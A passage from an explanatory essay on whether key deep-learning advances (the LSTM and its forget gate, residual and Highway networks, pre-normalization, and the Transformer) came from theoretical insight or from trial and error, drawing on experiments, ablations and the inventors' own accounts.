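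They tested the LSTM on artificial tasks. They had recently found that guessing weights at random solved many of the field's test problems faster than the proposed learning algorithms, so they mostly chose tasks that needed too many weights, or weights too precise, to find by guessing. In one task, the network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence until the end. An older training method for recurrent networks succeeded in at most 78% of trials with a delay of four steps and in none with a delay of ten. The LSTM succeeded in all 18 trials with a delay of 100 steps, after an average of 5,040 training sequences. In harder versions, it still succeeded with delays of 1,000 steps filled with distracting symbols.

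The dates support the view that the theory came first. The thesis was written in 1991, a technical report on the LSTM followed in 1995, and the journal paper appeared in 1997. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, recalls that the thesis led to the LSTM's basic principles. His recollection as an inventor of the LSTM would be weak evidence on its own, but the 1997 paper cites specific pages of the thesis for the analysis of vanishing gradients.

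### The forget gate and its side effect

In most of the 1997 experiments, the training program reset the network after every sequence. A continuous stream of input has no breaks between sequences, and the original cell can only add to its contents. *Learning to Forget* (Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins, 2000) pointed out that the contents may then grow without limit until the network breaks down. On continual versions of standard test problems, the original LSTM failed, as did every other algorithm they tried.

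They solved these problems by adding a forget gate, f_t, which multiplies the old contents by a number between 0 and 1. With this addition, the LSTM took roughly the form that researchers still use:

f_t = σ(W_f·x_t + R_f·y_{t−1} + b_f)

i_t = σ(W_i·x_t + R_i·y_{t−1} + b_i)

o_t = σ(W_o·x_t + R_o·y_{t−1} + b_o)

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ tanh(W_c·x_t + R_c·y_{t−1} + b_c)

y_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

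Here x_t, y_t, c_t and the gates are lists of numbers. All but x_t have one entry per cell. W and R are tables of weights, and the b terms are adjustable constants called biases. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, tanh is a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

The forget gate came from observing a failure and understanding its cause, but it weakens the property that motivated the cell. Each step back through the cell now multiplies the error signal by f_t instead of by 1. If the weights and biases start at small random values, f_t starts near 0.5, and the signal falls to about a thousandth of its size in ten steps. Gers and colleagues recommended starting b_f at a positive value. A value of 1 puts f_t near 0.73, which leaves only about 4% of the signal after ten steps, but training can use this larger signal to move the gate closer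 to 1. Many later users overlooked this recommendation.

### What large searches found

The LSTM has so many parts that one might suspect some are arbitrary. Two groups tested this by trying a large number of alternatives.

Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2016), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants that each changed one thing. Their standard version also had peepholes, connections that let the gates read the cell's contents directly. They tested every design on speech, handwriting and the harmonies of Bach chorales. For each of the 27 combinations of design and task, they tried 200 random settings of the learning rate, network size and other choices. The 5,400 runs took almost 15 years of processor time. None of the variants was significantly better than the standard LSTM.

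Removing either the forget gate or the function that limits the size of the cell's output significantly hurt performance on all three tasks. Removing the input or output gate hurt performance on speech and handwriting but not on music. Removing the peepholes made no significant difference on any task, although their inventors had plausibly argued that cells needed them to learn precise timing. The learning rate alone explained more than two thirds of the variation in results on each task.

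Schmidhuber was a co-author, so a favourable conclusion about the LSTM might deserve some caution. But Jozefowicz and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion with a much wider search. Their program kept a list of the 100 best architectures so far. It began with two, the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler design from 2014 that combines the roles of the input and forget gates. It then made random changes, such as swapping an addition for a multiplication or inserting another function. It discarded candidates that could not memorize five symbols and tested the rest on arithmetic, on artificial text with nested tags, and on predicting words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The program evaluated about 10,000 architectures, of which 1,000 passed the memory test. In total, it evaluated 230,000 combinations of architecture and settings.

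The best architectures it found were small modifications of the GRU. The table gives results for one of them, MUT1, and for several human designs. The last column is perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for models with 20 million weights, trained with dropout.

| Architecture | Arithmetic, accuracy | Nested tags, accuracy | English text, perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 29.5% | 32.1% | 97.7 |
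| LSTM without forget gate | 29.3% | 23.4% | 100.8 |
| LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 81.4 |
| LSTM with forget bias of 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 79.8 |
| GRU | 89.6% | 46.0% | 91.7 |
| MUT1 | 92.1% | 47.5% | 94.6 |

MUT1 did best on the two artificial tasks but much worse than the LSTM on English text in this setting. The search had not used dropout, because models with dropout were too large and required too much computation to evaluate thousands of times, so it had selected architectures under different conditions from those of the final test. No architecture consistently beat both the LSTM and the GRU.

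Jozefowicz and colleagues recommended starting the forget bias at 1 in every LSTM. They say that this closes the gap between the LSTM and the GRU. It does for arithmetic, but on nested tags it closes only a little over half of the gap. Gers and colleagues had already given the same advice in 2000, and the reason for it follows directly from the analysis of vanishing gradients. The enormous search by Jozefowicz and colleagues therefore mainly confirmed something already known from theory fifteen years earlier.

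They also concluded that the forget gate matters little for language modelling. The results for their smallest models support this, but in the larger models in the table, removing the gate raises perplexity from 81.4 to 100.8, which is worse than the plain network's.

These results don't rule out that trial and error could have produced the LSTM or something better. Greff's group tried only single changes, and Jozefowicz's group acknowledged that its search found nothing very different from its starting designs. That search also required every candidate to compress the past into a fixed-size state, so it could not have arrived at the Transformer's attention.

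Gated networks could also be designed without an analysis of gradients. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Forget Gate*, recount that Kyunghyun Cho knew little about the LSTM when he and his collaborators designed the GRU. Cho was thinking of a computer processor, which overwrites and reads only some of its memory registers at each step. This analogy gave the design a clear rationale, so the process was still far from blind search.

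Their own experiments suggest that the standard LSTM has more gates than it needs. They kept only the forget gate, f_t, and let new information enter in proportion to roughly 1 − f_t. They set the gate's starting biases with a formula based on how far back the relevant information might lie. The network classified 99% of handwritten digits correctly when reading the images pixel by pixel, compared with 98.5% for the standard LSTM. With the pixels in shuffled order, the figures were 92.5% and 91%. These results are consistent with Greff and colleagues' finding that removing the input gate hurt performance, because Greff and colleagues let new information enter unchecked, while this network uses the forget gate to limit it.

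### An early insight outside the measured total

By the definition used here, the LSTM's memory cell is one of the clearest insight-driven innovations in deep learning, because its design follows from an earlier analysis of why networks failed. The gates also have a stated reason, though fewer might have been enough.

The LSTM was also successful in practice. Schmidhuber reports that by 2016 LSTMs used more than a quarter of the computing power that Google's data centres devoted to running trained networks. But the MIT study uses the LSTM as its reference algorithm, so the LSTM's compute-equivalent gain is 1× by construction and its log share is zero.

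An accounting that started in 1990 would include a gain from the LSTM, but its size would depend heavily on the task. With a delay of 100 steps, ordinary backpropagation still failed after five million training sequences, about 1,000 times as many as the LSTM needed. On the Penn Treebank, the LSTM's advantage was much smaller, and the comparison did not measure how much compute the LSTM would save. Even a 10× gain over earlier recurrent networks, if added to the MIT estimate for 2023, would give the LSTM a log share of 22% and reduce the Transformer's from 72% to 56%.

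## Residual networks: a training failure, a simple fix and a disputed origin

A residual connection adds the input of a few layers to their output, so that a signal can pass those layers unchanged. The LSTM's memory cell, which came from an analysis of vanishing gradients, does much the same from one time step to the next. The four Microsoft researchers who introduced residual connections in 2015 gave a different reason for them, although people often assume that these also came from studying vanishing gradients. Their origin matters for the split between understanding and trial and error because every standard Transformer contains residual connections.

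### Deeper networks that trained worse

In the years after AlexNet, image classifiers became more accurate as they became deeper. AlexNet had 8 layers, and two leading networks in the 2014 ImageNet contest had 19 and 22. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) tested whether adding more layers would keep helping. It compared two "plain" networks, ordinary stacks of layers, on ImageNet. The 34-layer network mislabeled 28.54% of new images, slightly more than the 18-layer network's 27.94%.

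The 34-layer network had a higher error than the 18-layer one on the training images as well as on new ones, throughout training. Overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training images and does worse on new ones, would have produced a low error on the training images. Kaiming He and colleagues called this the degradation problem. They saw it again on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. A plain network with 56 layers had higher training and test errors than one with 20 layers, and with 110 layers the error was above 60%. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem.

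### Making it easy to do nothing

The researchers reasoned that if 16 layers that exactly copy their input were added to a trained 18-layer network, the resulting 34-layer network would have the same error. A 34-layer network at least as good as the 18-layer one therefore exists, but training failed to find it. They inferred that gradient descent may have difficulty getting a stack of nonlinear layers to copy its input.

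Their fix makes copying the default. If x is the input to a block of two or three layers and H(x) is the output the network needs, a plain block has to compute all of H(x). A residual block computes only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, and adds the input back:

y = x + F(x)

The block copies its input when its weights are zero. If the best output is close to the input, the block only has to learn a small correction. The addition needs no extra weights and almost no compute, so researchers can directly compare plain and residual networks of the same depth.

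| Layers | Plain network, ImageNet error | Residual network, ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

On CIFAR-10, the test error of residual networks fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56 and 6.43% with 110. A network with 1,202 layers also trained without difficulty, but its test error was higher, at 7.93%, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. A group of residual networks with up to 152 layers won the 2015 ImageNet contest. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions for 3.57% of the images, compared with 6.7% for the previous year's winner.

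The argument shows that a better solution exists, but not why training fails to find it. Kaiming He and colleagues guessed that deep plain networks might converge exponentially slowly, and left the reason to future work. They found that layers in residual networks generally produce smaller outputs than those in plain networks, which fits the idea that each block makes a small correction.

### The gradient explanation

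The usual explanation of residual connections starts from the chain rule. The slope of a residual block is 1 + F′(x), where the slope of a plain block would be F′(x) alone. Writing x_l for the input to block l and applying the formula repeatedly gives the input to any later block L:

x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_{l+1}) + … + F(x_{L−1})

The gradient at block l is then

∂loss/∂x_l = ∂loss/∂x_L · (1 + ∂S/∂x_l)

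where S is the sum of all the F terms. The 1 is a direct path, along which the error signal at block L reaches block l without passing through any weights. Suppose that F′ is 0.01 in each of 50 blocks. Without the added input, the signal would shrink to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of its size. With it, the signal grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6.

In the paper, Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause of the degradation problem. Their plain networks used batch normalization, which keeps the forward signals from dying out, and they checked that the gradients had a healthy size as well. The 34-layer plain network also reached a respectable accuracy, which would be hard to explain if its early layers had received almost no signal. The fix still looks like a cure for vanishing gradients, and Microsoft described it in similar terms when it announced the contest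 results in December 2015, naming signals that vanish from layer to layer as the main obstacle to depth.

Their check rules out gradients that are too small, but gradients can be poor in other ways. In 2017 David Balduzzi and colleagues found that gradients in deep plain networks increasingly resemble random noise, even when their size is normal, and that residual connections greatly reduce the effect. So gradients may partly explain why residual networks work. But they are a poor account of how the Microsoft team found them, because the derivation above comes from a paper the team published three months later.

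### Highway networks and the line from 1991

In May 2015, seven months before the residual network paper, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had proposed another solution to the same problem. Each layer of a Highway network computes

y = T(x)·H(x) + C(x)·x

where H(x) is the output of an ordinary layer. The gates T and C lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them from x. To keep the design simple, the group set C = 1 − T. A layer with T near 0 copies its input, and a layer with T near 1 behaves like a plain layer.

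Srivastava and colleagues named the LSTM as their inspiration for Highway networks. They also recommended starting the network with T close to 0, following advice from Gers and colleagues on starting the LSTM's gates. In the longer *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber add that their pilot experiments used a more complex block resembling an LSTM "unrolled in time". Highway networks are therefore insight-driven, and the insight goes back to the analysis of gradients in Hochreiter's thesis. On handwritten digits, a 100-layer Highway network reached a loss more than 100 times lower than a plain network of similar size.

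*Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) argues that residual networks belong to the same line of research. Schmidhuber's timeline runs from the 1991 thesis through the LSTM and Highway networks to the Microsoft paper, whose design he regards as a Highway network with its gates always open. The credit matters a great deal because, by his account, the Microsoft paper is the most cited scientific article of the century.

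The algebra mostly supports him. Setting both gates, T and C, to 1 in the general Highway formula gives y = H(x) + x, which is a residual block. But the simplified networks that his group tested could not take this form, because their gates always added up to 1. With T at one half, for example, a layer outputs half of H(x) + x.

Kaiming He and colleagues called Highway networks "concurrent" work and cited them as an earlier report of the degradation problem. They pointed out that their own shortcut connections have no weights and never close, and that Highway networks had not shown accuracy gains beyond 100 layers. On CIFAR-10, the 110-layer residual network had an error of 6.43% with 1.7 million weights, while the best Highway network had 7.54% with 2.3 million. They also traced shortcut connections to older sources, including textbooks from the 1990s that describe a direct linear connection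 from a network's input to its output. They compared their approach to numerical methods for differential equations that converge faster by solving for corrections instead of whole solutions.

Schmidhuber has a strong case that his group first published a deep feedforward network of this general kind, although as a co-author of the LSTM and Highway papers he is hardly neutral. The Microsoft team knew of Highway networks by December 2015, but neither that nor the earlier publication shows that the Highway gates gave them the idea for residual networks.

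### How the Microsoft team described the discovery

Two accounts from the team's side suggest a less orderly process than the paper does. Microsoft said in its announcement that the researchers had toyed for months with ways of adding layers and found the design after "a lot of trial and error". Jian Sun, who led the project, said the team hadn't believed a single idea could matter so much.

Xiangyu Zhang, the paper's second author, gave a more specific history in a 2019 profile, reprinted in Xi'an Jiaotong University's *【校友建功立业风采】张祥雨*. Earlier in 2015 the team had beaten the estimated human error rate on ImageNet, but Zhang was dissatisfied because the result depended so heavily on tuning and combining models. He studied GoogLeNet, the 22-layer winner from 2014, to learn how it achieved high accuracy with so little compute. After several months he concluded that the key was a short path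 through each of its blocks. This path had only one small layer, while the others had more.

Zhang then designed what he called a fractal network, with blocks that branched repeatedly but always kept one short path. Kaiming He found it too complicated and suggested looking for a simpler form. Zhang reasoned that the shortest path determines how easily a network trains, while the longest determines what it can compute. The shortest possible path has no layers, and a block with such a path is a residual block.

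The copying argument does not appear in this history, so it may be partly a later rationalization. But earlier evidence supports the paper's version. He and Sun had already reported in another 2015 paper that accuracy can fall as layers are added, so the team knew about the failure before it had the fix.

These accounts can all be true. If so, the invention combined inspection with guided trial. The researchers saw a specific failure, studied why another network avoided it, and then tried designs for months based on a guess about short paths. Under the definition used here, residual connections are mostly insight-driven, but the insight came from studying how networks behaved and owed little to a theory of gradients. If Highway networks did influence the team, theory would deserve more of the credit.

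### An explanation that improved the design

The theory came in March 2016, when He, Zhang and colleagues published their derivation of the direct path in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*. The derivation also exposed a flaw in their original block. After each addition, the block applied a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the path between blocks was not entirely direct.

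They first tested the effect of obstructing the path. Halving the signal on every shortcut of a 110-layer network, which has 54 blocks, should shrink the direct signal to 0.5⁵⁴ of its size, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The network failed to train properly, and its error was above 20%, compared with 6.61% for the original. Replacing each shortcut with a small adjustable layer raised the error to 12.22%, even though such a layer could have learned to copy its input. This suggests that the obstruction interfered with training rather than limiting what the network could represent.

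They then moved the ReLU and the batch normalization to different places in the block. The table gives errors on CIFAR-10.

| Arrangement | Clear path? | 110 layers | 164 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with ReLU after the addition | No | 6.61% | 5.93% |
| Batch normalization and ReLU after the addition | No | 8.17% | 6.50% |
| ReLU just before the addition | Yes | 7.84% | 6.14% |
| ReLU before each weight layer | Yes | 6.71% | 5.91% |
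| Batch normalization and ReLU before each weight layer | Yes | 6.37% | 5.46% |

The derivation narrowed the options to three arrangements with a clear path, but researchers needed experiments to choose among them, and only one clearly beat the original. Putting the ReLU just before the addition does harm because F can then never be negative, so the signal can only grow from block to block.

The best arrangement, called pre-activation, helps most in very deep networks, as the derivation predicts. With 1,001 layers, it cut the error from 7.61% to 4.92%, and the training loss fell much faster. On ImageNet, it cut the error of a 200-layer network from 21.8% to 20.7%, but the original version of that network had trained well and was overfitting. He and colleagues attributed part of the improvement to batch normalization's tendency to reduce overfitting, which is unrelated to the direct path.

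They also tested Highway-style gates, which reached 8.70% at best. The result depended heavily on the gates' starting bias. The network succeeded with a bias of −6 but failed with every value they tried from 0 to −5. Srivastava, writing as flukeskywalker in *Weighted Skip Connections are Not Harmful for Deep Nets*, objects that mistakes in the experiments led to wrong conclusions about gates, and provides code for a new comparison at 110 layers. This sensitivity to one setting is a reason not to conclude from the experiment that gates are harmful in general.

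Researchers have recently returned to the question of how much to alter the direct path. *Skip Connections*, an online primer, describes Hyper-Connections, a 2024 design that replaces the single path with several and learns how to mix them. In 2025 another group found that unrestricted mixing can make training unstable. It restricted the mixing weights to tables whose rows and columns each add up to 1, so that mixing averages the signals and cannot amplify them. The 2016 analysis had already described this danger, since repeated multiplication along the shortcut can make a signal explode as well as vanish.

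### Moving normalization in the Transformer

The original Transformer of 2017 normalized the signal after each addition, which obstructs the direct path much as the ReLU did in the first residual networks:

x_{l+1} = Norm(x_l + F(x_l))

Most later language models use pre-normalization, which leaves the path clear:

x_{l+1} = x_l + F(Norm(x_l))

OpenAI adopted this order for GPT-2 in 2019 and likened it to the pre-activation residual network. This suggests, but does not prove, that the 2016 analysis inspired the change.

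Ruibin Xiong and colleagues gave a detailed explanation in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020). They calculated the expected size of the gradients at the start of training. In the original arrangement, gradients near the output are large however many layers the network has, so a high learning rate makes training unstable. Developers had avoided this by starting with a period of small steps, called a warm-up. With pre-normalization, these gradients shrink in proportion to the square root of the number of layers, and the group could train without a warm-up. Kaiming He and colleagues had similarly noted in 2016 that pre-activation networks did not need the warm-up they had used for the original 110-layer network.

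Pre-normalization is one of the few techniques derived from residual networks with a measured compute-equivalent gain, which was 1.87× in the MIT ablations. Its real contribution is probably smaller, because the small changes saved much less compute together than their separate figures suggest.

### Why the gain is hard to count

An efficiency gain reduces the compute needed for a result that the older method could also reach, while an enabling gain makes possible a result that the older method would not reach with any practical amount of compute. Residual connections provide both, depending on the network's depth. With 18 layers, they barely changed the final accuracy but made training converge faster. With 34 layers, they reduced the error to a level that the plain version did not reach. The ratio of the two networks' compute can't measure the gain if one of them never reaches the target.

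Better starting weights also matter more in deeper networks. The tutorial *Deep Residual Networks* (He, 2016) describes a correction to the scale of the starting weights that made a 22-layer network converge faster and allowed a 30-layer network to converge at all. According to the tutorial, networks with more than about 10 layers need careful starting weights or batch normalization, those with more than 30 need shortcuts, and those with more than 100 need shortcuts with a clear path. An ablation in a shallow network would therefore show little benefit from residual connections.

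The measured gain also depends on which network is used as the reference. VGG-16, a well-known network from 2014, used 15.3 billion multiply-add operations per image and had an error of 28.07% in the Microsoft team's tests. The team's 18-layer plain network had a slightly lower error with 1.8 billion, so compute per image at that accuracy had already fallen 8.5-fold without residual connections. An older network from the same team, also without them, had an error of 24.27%, so they weren't needed to match the 34-layer residual network's 25.03% either. But the 152-layer residual network reached 21.43%, and no network without residual connections came close in that comparison.

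Transformer language models have a residual connection around every attention step and every feedforward step. The MIT study does not measure the contribution of these connections, because its modern and Retro Transformers both have them. Their contribution is included in the 352× gain from the LSTM to the early Transformer, which has a log share of 72%. If a deep Transformer needs both attention and residual connections to train well, removing either would lose most of that gain. In ablations, each would then appear to account for nearly 72%, although the two together cannot account for more than 72%. Splitting the credit evenly would give each 36%, but no experiment supports that division.

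The 44× estimate for image classifiers uses AlexNet's accuracy as a fixed target, so it can capture faster training but not the higher accuracy that became possible with 152 layers.

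## The Transformer: the largest measured gain and how it was found

A Transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feedforward layers, which process each token separately. Each layer has a residual connection around it. Attention replaces the state that an LSTM carries from one token to the next. In the MIT estimate, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers has a log share of 72%. The inventors had good reasons for this change, but they needed a lot of experimentation to get it to work, and there is little sign that they expected its advantage to grow with compute.

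### How attention works

In *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, Uszkoreit (2017) explains attention with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The meaning of "bank" depends on "river", which comes four words later. A recurrent network has to read the words in between before it can connect the two. An attention layer compares "bank" directly with every other word and can draw mostly on "river".

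Each token enters the layer as a list of numbers. The layer multiplies this list by three tables of weights to get three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. To update "bank", it compares the query of "bank" with the key of every token, including "bank" itself, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the whole operation as

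Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d_k)·V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. The product Q·Kᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, found by multiplying a query and a key entry by entry and adding up the results. Softmax turns a set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

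Suppose the query of "bank" is (1, 1, 0, 2). The calculation below uses invented keys and values for three of the words. Since d_k is 4, the layer divides each score by its square root, 2.

| Token | Key | Score | Score divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (10, 0) |
| crossing | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |

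The output for "bank" is 0.24 × (10, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10), or about (2.4, 6.7). It now consists mostly of information from "river". Training adjusts the three tables of weights so that useful pairs of tokens get high scores.

The division by √d_k has a short derivation. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their score has variance d_k, so with keys of 64 numbers a typical score is about 8 in size. Scores that large push softmax toward giving one token nearly all the weight, where the gradient is extremely small. Dividing by √d_k brings the typical size back to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that this was the problem. They were trying to explain an earlier study's finding that unscaled dot-product scores did worse than an alternative when keys were long.

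A single weighted average also blurs together information from different places, so the Transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values. The standard 2017 model had eight heads per layer and combined their outputs.

### Processing every position at once

An LSTM can't compute its state at token 100 until it has the state at token 99. Attention has no such dependence within a layer. The queries, keys and values of all the tokens come from numbers already available, so a chip can compute every score in one large matrix multiplication. A language model must not use the later tokens it is learning to predict, so the layer sets their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. The model can then learn from its predictions at every position of a passage in a single pass. This parallelism helps only in training,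 because a Transformer still generates text one token at a time.

Without recurrence, the network has no built-in information about word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token to mark its position.

"Attention Is All You Need" compares attention with the alternatives theoretically. In the table, n is the number of tokens, d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token, and k is the number of neighboring tokens that a convolution (a layer with a sliding window) combines at once. The formulas leave out constant factors.

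| Layer | Operations | Steps that have to run in order | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n²·d | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | n·d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k·n·d² | 1 | log_k(n) |

Self-attention means attention among the tokens of one sequence. For a 100-token sentence with each token represented by 512 numbers, it takes about 5 million operations, against 26 million for recurrence. At 1,024 tokens, it takes twice as many operations as recurrence. The last column matters for learning because, Vaswani and colleagues argued, a network learns a connection between distant tokens more easily when signals have a shorter path to travel. As part of this argument for replacing recurrent networks, they cited work on vanishing gradients by Hochreiter, Bengio and others, including the analysis that had led to the LSTM.

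### The bottleneck that led to attention

Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks. In 2014 neural translation systems used one recurrent network, the encoder, to compress a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and another, the decoder, to produce the translation from that list. Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues had found that translations got rapidly worse as sentences got longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) conjectured that the fixed length was a bottleneck, because the encoder had to compress a long sentence into as many numbers as a short one.

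Instead, they gave the decoder access to the whole source sentence. Their encoder kept a separate list of numbers for every source word. Before the decoder produced each word of the translation, a small network scored all the source words for relevance, softmax turned the scores into weights, and the decoder received the weighted average of the lists.

On English-to-French translation, adding attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, from 17.8 to 26.8. A version with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words beat the version without attention trained on sentences of up to 50. The version without attention translated the beginning of one long sentence well, but then changed a decision based on a doctor's status as a health care worker into one based on his state of health.

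Attention may not account for the whole improvement, because the new encoder also read the sentence in both directions and the old one read it in only one. The results by sentence length are better evidence. The old network's scores dropped sharply on long sentences, while the best version with attention showed no decline even at 50 words or more, as the conjecture predicted. This first form of attention is insight-driven by the definition used here, because researchers observed a specific failure, proposed a cause and designed a remedy for it.

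### Replacing recurrence

Bahdanau and colleagues kept both recurrent networks. Jakob Uszkoreit, a Google researcher, thought attention could replace them. In 2016 he and three colleagues published a small network that used attention without recurrence, but it handled only short pieces of text, and his co-authors moved on to using it in products. Uszkoreit has recalled that many people were sceptical of going further, including his father, a well-known computational linguist. Uszkoreit expected self-attention to be more efficient and therefore more effective.

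A footnote in *Attention Is All You Need* describes who did what. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed the first models. Noam Shazeer contributed the scaled scores, the multiple heads and the position pattern. Niki Parmar tuned and evaluated "countless model variants", and Llion Jones also experimented with new variants.

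The group gave speed as the main motive for the project. They argued in the introduction that recurrence prevents parallel computation within a training example, which becomes critical for long sequences because memory limits how many of them a chip can process together. Three earlier designs, the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S, had already used convolutions to process all positions in parallel, but they needed more operations to connect words that were further apart.

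On English-to-German translation, the best earlier single model had a BLEU score of 26.0. The Transformer's base version scored 27.3 after training for 12 hours on eight chips, with about a sixth of the earlier model's estimated training compute. A larger version scored 28.4 after training for three and a half days.

### What experiments settled

"Attention Is All You Need" reports tests of 18 variants of the base model, which scored 25.8 BLEU on the sentences used for these comparisons. Each variant changes one design choice, except that those with a different number of attention heads also change the size of each head to keep computation constant.

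| Design choice | Base model | BLEU of the variants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 8 | 24.9 with 1, 25.5 with 4, 25.8 with 16, 25.4 with 32 |
| Length of each key | 64 | 25.1 with 16, 25.4 with 32 |
| Number of layers | 6 | 23.7 with 2, 25.3 with 4, 25.5 with 8 |
| Length of each token's list | 512 | 24.5 with 256, 26.0 with 1,024 |
| Width of the feedforward layer | 2,048 | 25.4 with 1,024, 26.2 with 4,096 |
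| Dropout rate | 0.1 | 24.6 with 0, 25.5 with 0.2 |
| Label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions | 0.1 | 25.3 with 0, 25.7 with 0.2 |
| Position encoding | Sine and cosine | 25.7 with learned values |

Fifteen of the 18 variants are within one point of the base model. The other three are a network with only two layers, a much narrower network and one without dropout. So the exact settings mattered fairly little, although one point is not trivial, since the base model beat earlier single systems by 1.3. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, later found that larger models were similarly insensitive. The loss varied by only a few percent across a wide range of depths, widths and numbers of heads when the number of weights was held fixed.

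The design choices tested in the table came partly from theory and partly from trial and error. The group had argued that one head would blur information, and using a single head did lower the score by 0.9 points, but the argument did not imply that eight was the right number. They had also hypothesized that the sine and cosine pattern would make relative positions easy to learn, but learned values worked almost equally well. They kept the pattern because it might extend to longer sequences than those in training. Uszkoreit's post describes the number of processing steps as "chosen empirically".

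None of the published variants brings back recurrence or removes the residual connections. The table therefore shows how sensitive the finished design was to its settings, not how much searching the group did to reach it.

### How the inventors remember the work

Several of the inventors have since described much more trial and error than the paper does. According to Uszkoreit, the first models roughly matched the best alternatives to LSTMs but were no better than LSTMs themselves. Progress stalled until early 2017, when Shazeer heard colleagues discussing the project in a corridor, joined it and wrote his own version of the code. Teammates have described his additions as "magic" and "alchemy". Uszkoreit says intuitive mechanisms like self-attention need very careful implementation before they show any sign of working.

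Aidan Gomez, then an undergraduate intern, has said that every component of the Transformer came from fast trial and error in the weeks before the submission deadline. The team tried many combinations of modules and removed whatever didn't help. Some surprising results came from bugs, such as forgetting to hide later tokens from the model.

Jones gave a similar account at a 2024 NVIDIA panel with seven of the inventors. The team had begun removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and to their surprise it got better. They had already bet on attention, but these experiments showed them how much of the performance came from it and how little else was necessary, which led to the paper's title.

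The inventors' recollections of how much they relied on luck and tinkering seem credible, even though people tend to improve a story over the years and the inventors have told this one many times. They have little reason to exaggerate the role of luck and tinkering, and the footnote about countless variants dates from 2017, when the paper was published.

### The match with parallel hardware

Shazeer was unhappy with LSTMs mainly because they used computers inefficiently. In The Batch's interview *AI Transformed*, he explains that modern chips do arithmetic much faster than they move data. When a chip multiplies one token's list of numbers by a table of weights, it reads each weight from memory and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. Shazeer estimates that it spends 99% of the time reading. If it processes 1,000 tokens together, it can use each weight 1,000 times per read.

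An LSTM can get some of this benefit by processing many separate sequences together. But the chip then has to store the intermediate results for all of them, which leaves less room for a larger model or longer sequences. A Transformer gets the same benefit from the tokens of a single sequence. In his *Hot Chips Keynote* slides, Shazeer (2025) listed just two advantages of the 2017 design: information flows better along the sequence, and the network runs at the speed of matrix multiplication.

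This speed may have inflated the compute savings in the original paper. Vaswani and colleagues estimated FLOPs by multiplying training time, the number of chips and a fixed speed for each type of chip. This method counts the time a chip spends waiting for data, so it overstates the FLOPs used by networks that often make the chip wait. Sanderson and colleagues used these figures in their estimate of 20× to 50×, so it may include some of the hardware advantage.

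The MIT estimate should not have this problem, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counts only FLOPs. If the Transformer's only advantage were speed, its compute-equivalent gain in that study would be 1×. Hardware can explain why people adopted Transformers and could afford to train very large ones, but not directly why a Transformer reaches the same loss with fewer operations.

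### Which benefits the inventors foresaw

Researchers could have predicted that attention would help, that the design would suit parallel chips, or that its advantage would grow with compute. The evidence that they did is very different for each prediction.

Bahdanau and colleagues predicted that attention would help and explained why. Uszkoreit made the stronger prediction that attention could replace recurrence altogether, but many colleagues doubted it and the first models didn't clearly support it. The fit with parallel chips is the best documented of the three, because the 2017 paper opens with the problem of sequential computation and lists in a table how many steps have to run in order for each type of layer.

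The paper doesn't predict that the advantage over LSTMs would grow. It reports that bigger Transformers did better, but it has no scaling law and doesn't compare them with LSTMs across different amounts of compute. Shazeer was thinking about scale soon afterwards. His slides from 2018, which he showed again in 2025, compare two model-written articles about Abraham Lincoln. The one by a model with 33 million weights called him an "American voodoo activist", while the one by a model with 5 billion was far more coherent. He went on to propose a model with 100 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. That comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 two years later. This showed remarkable foresight about the value of large Transformers, but it isn't a prediction that LSTMs would fall further behind.

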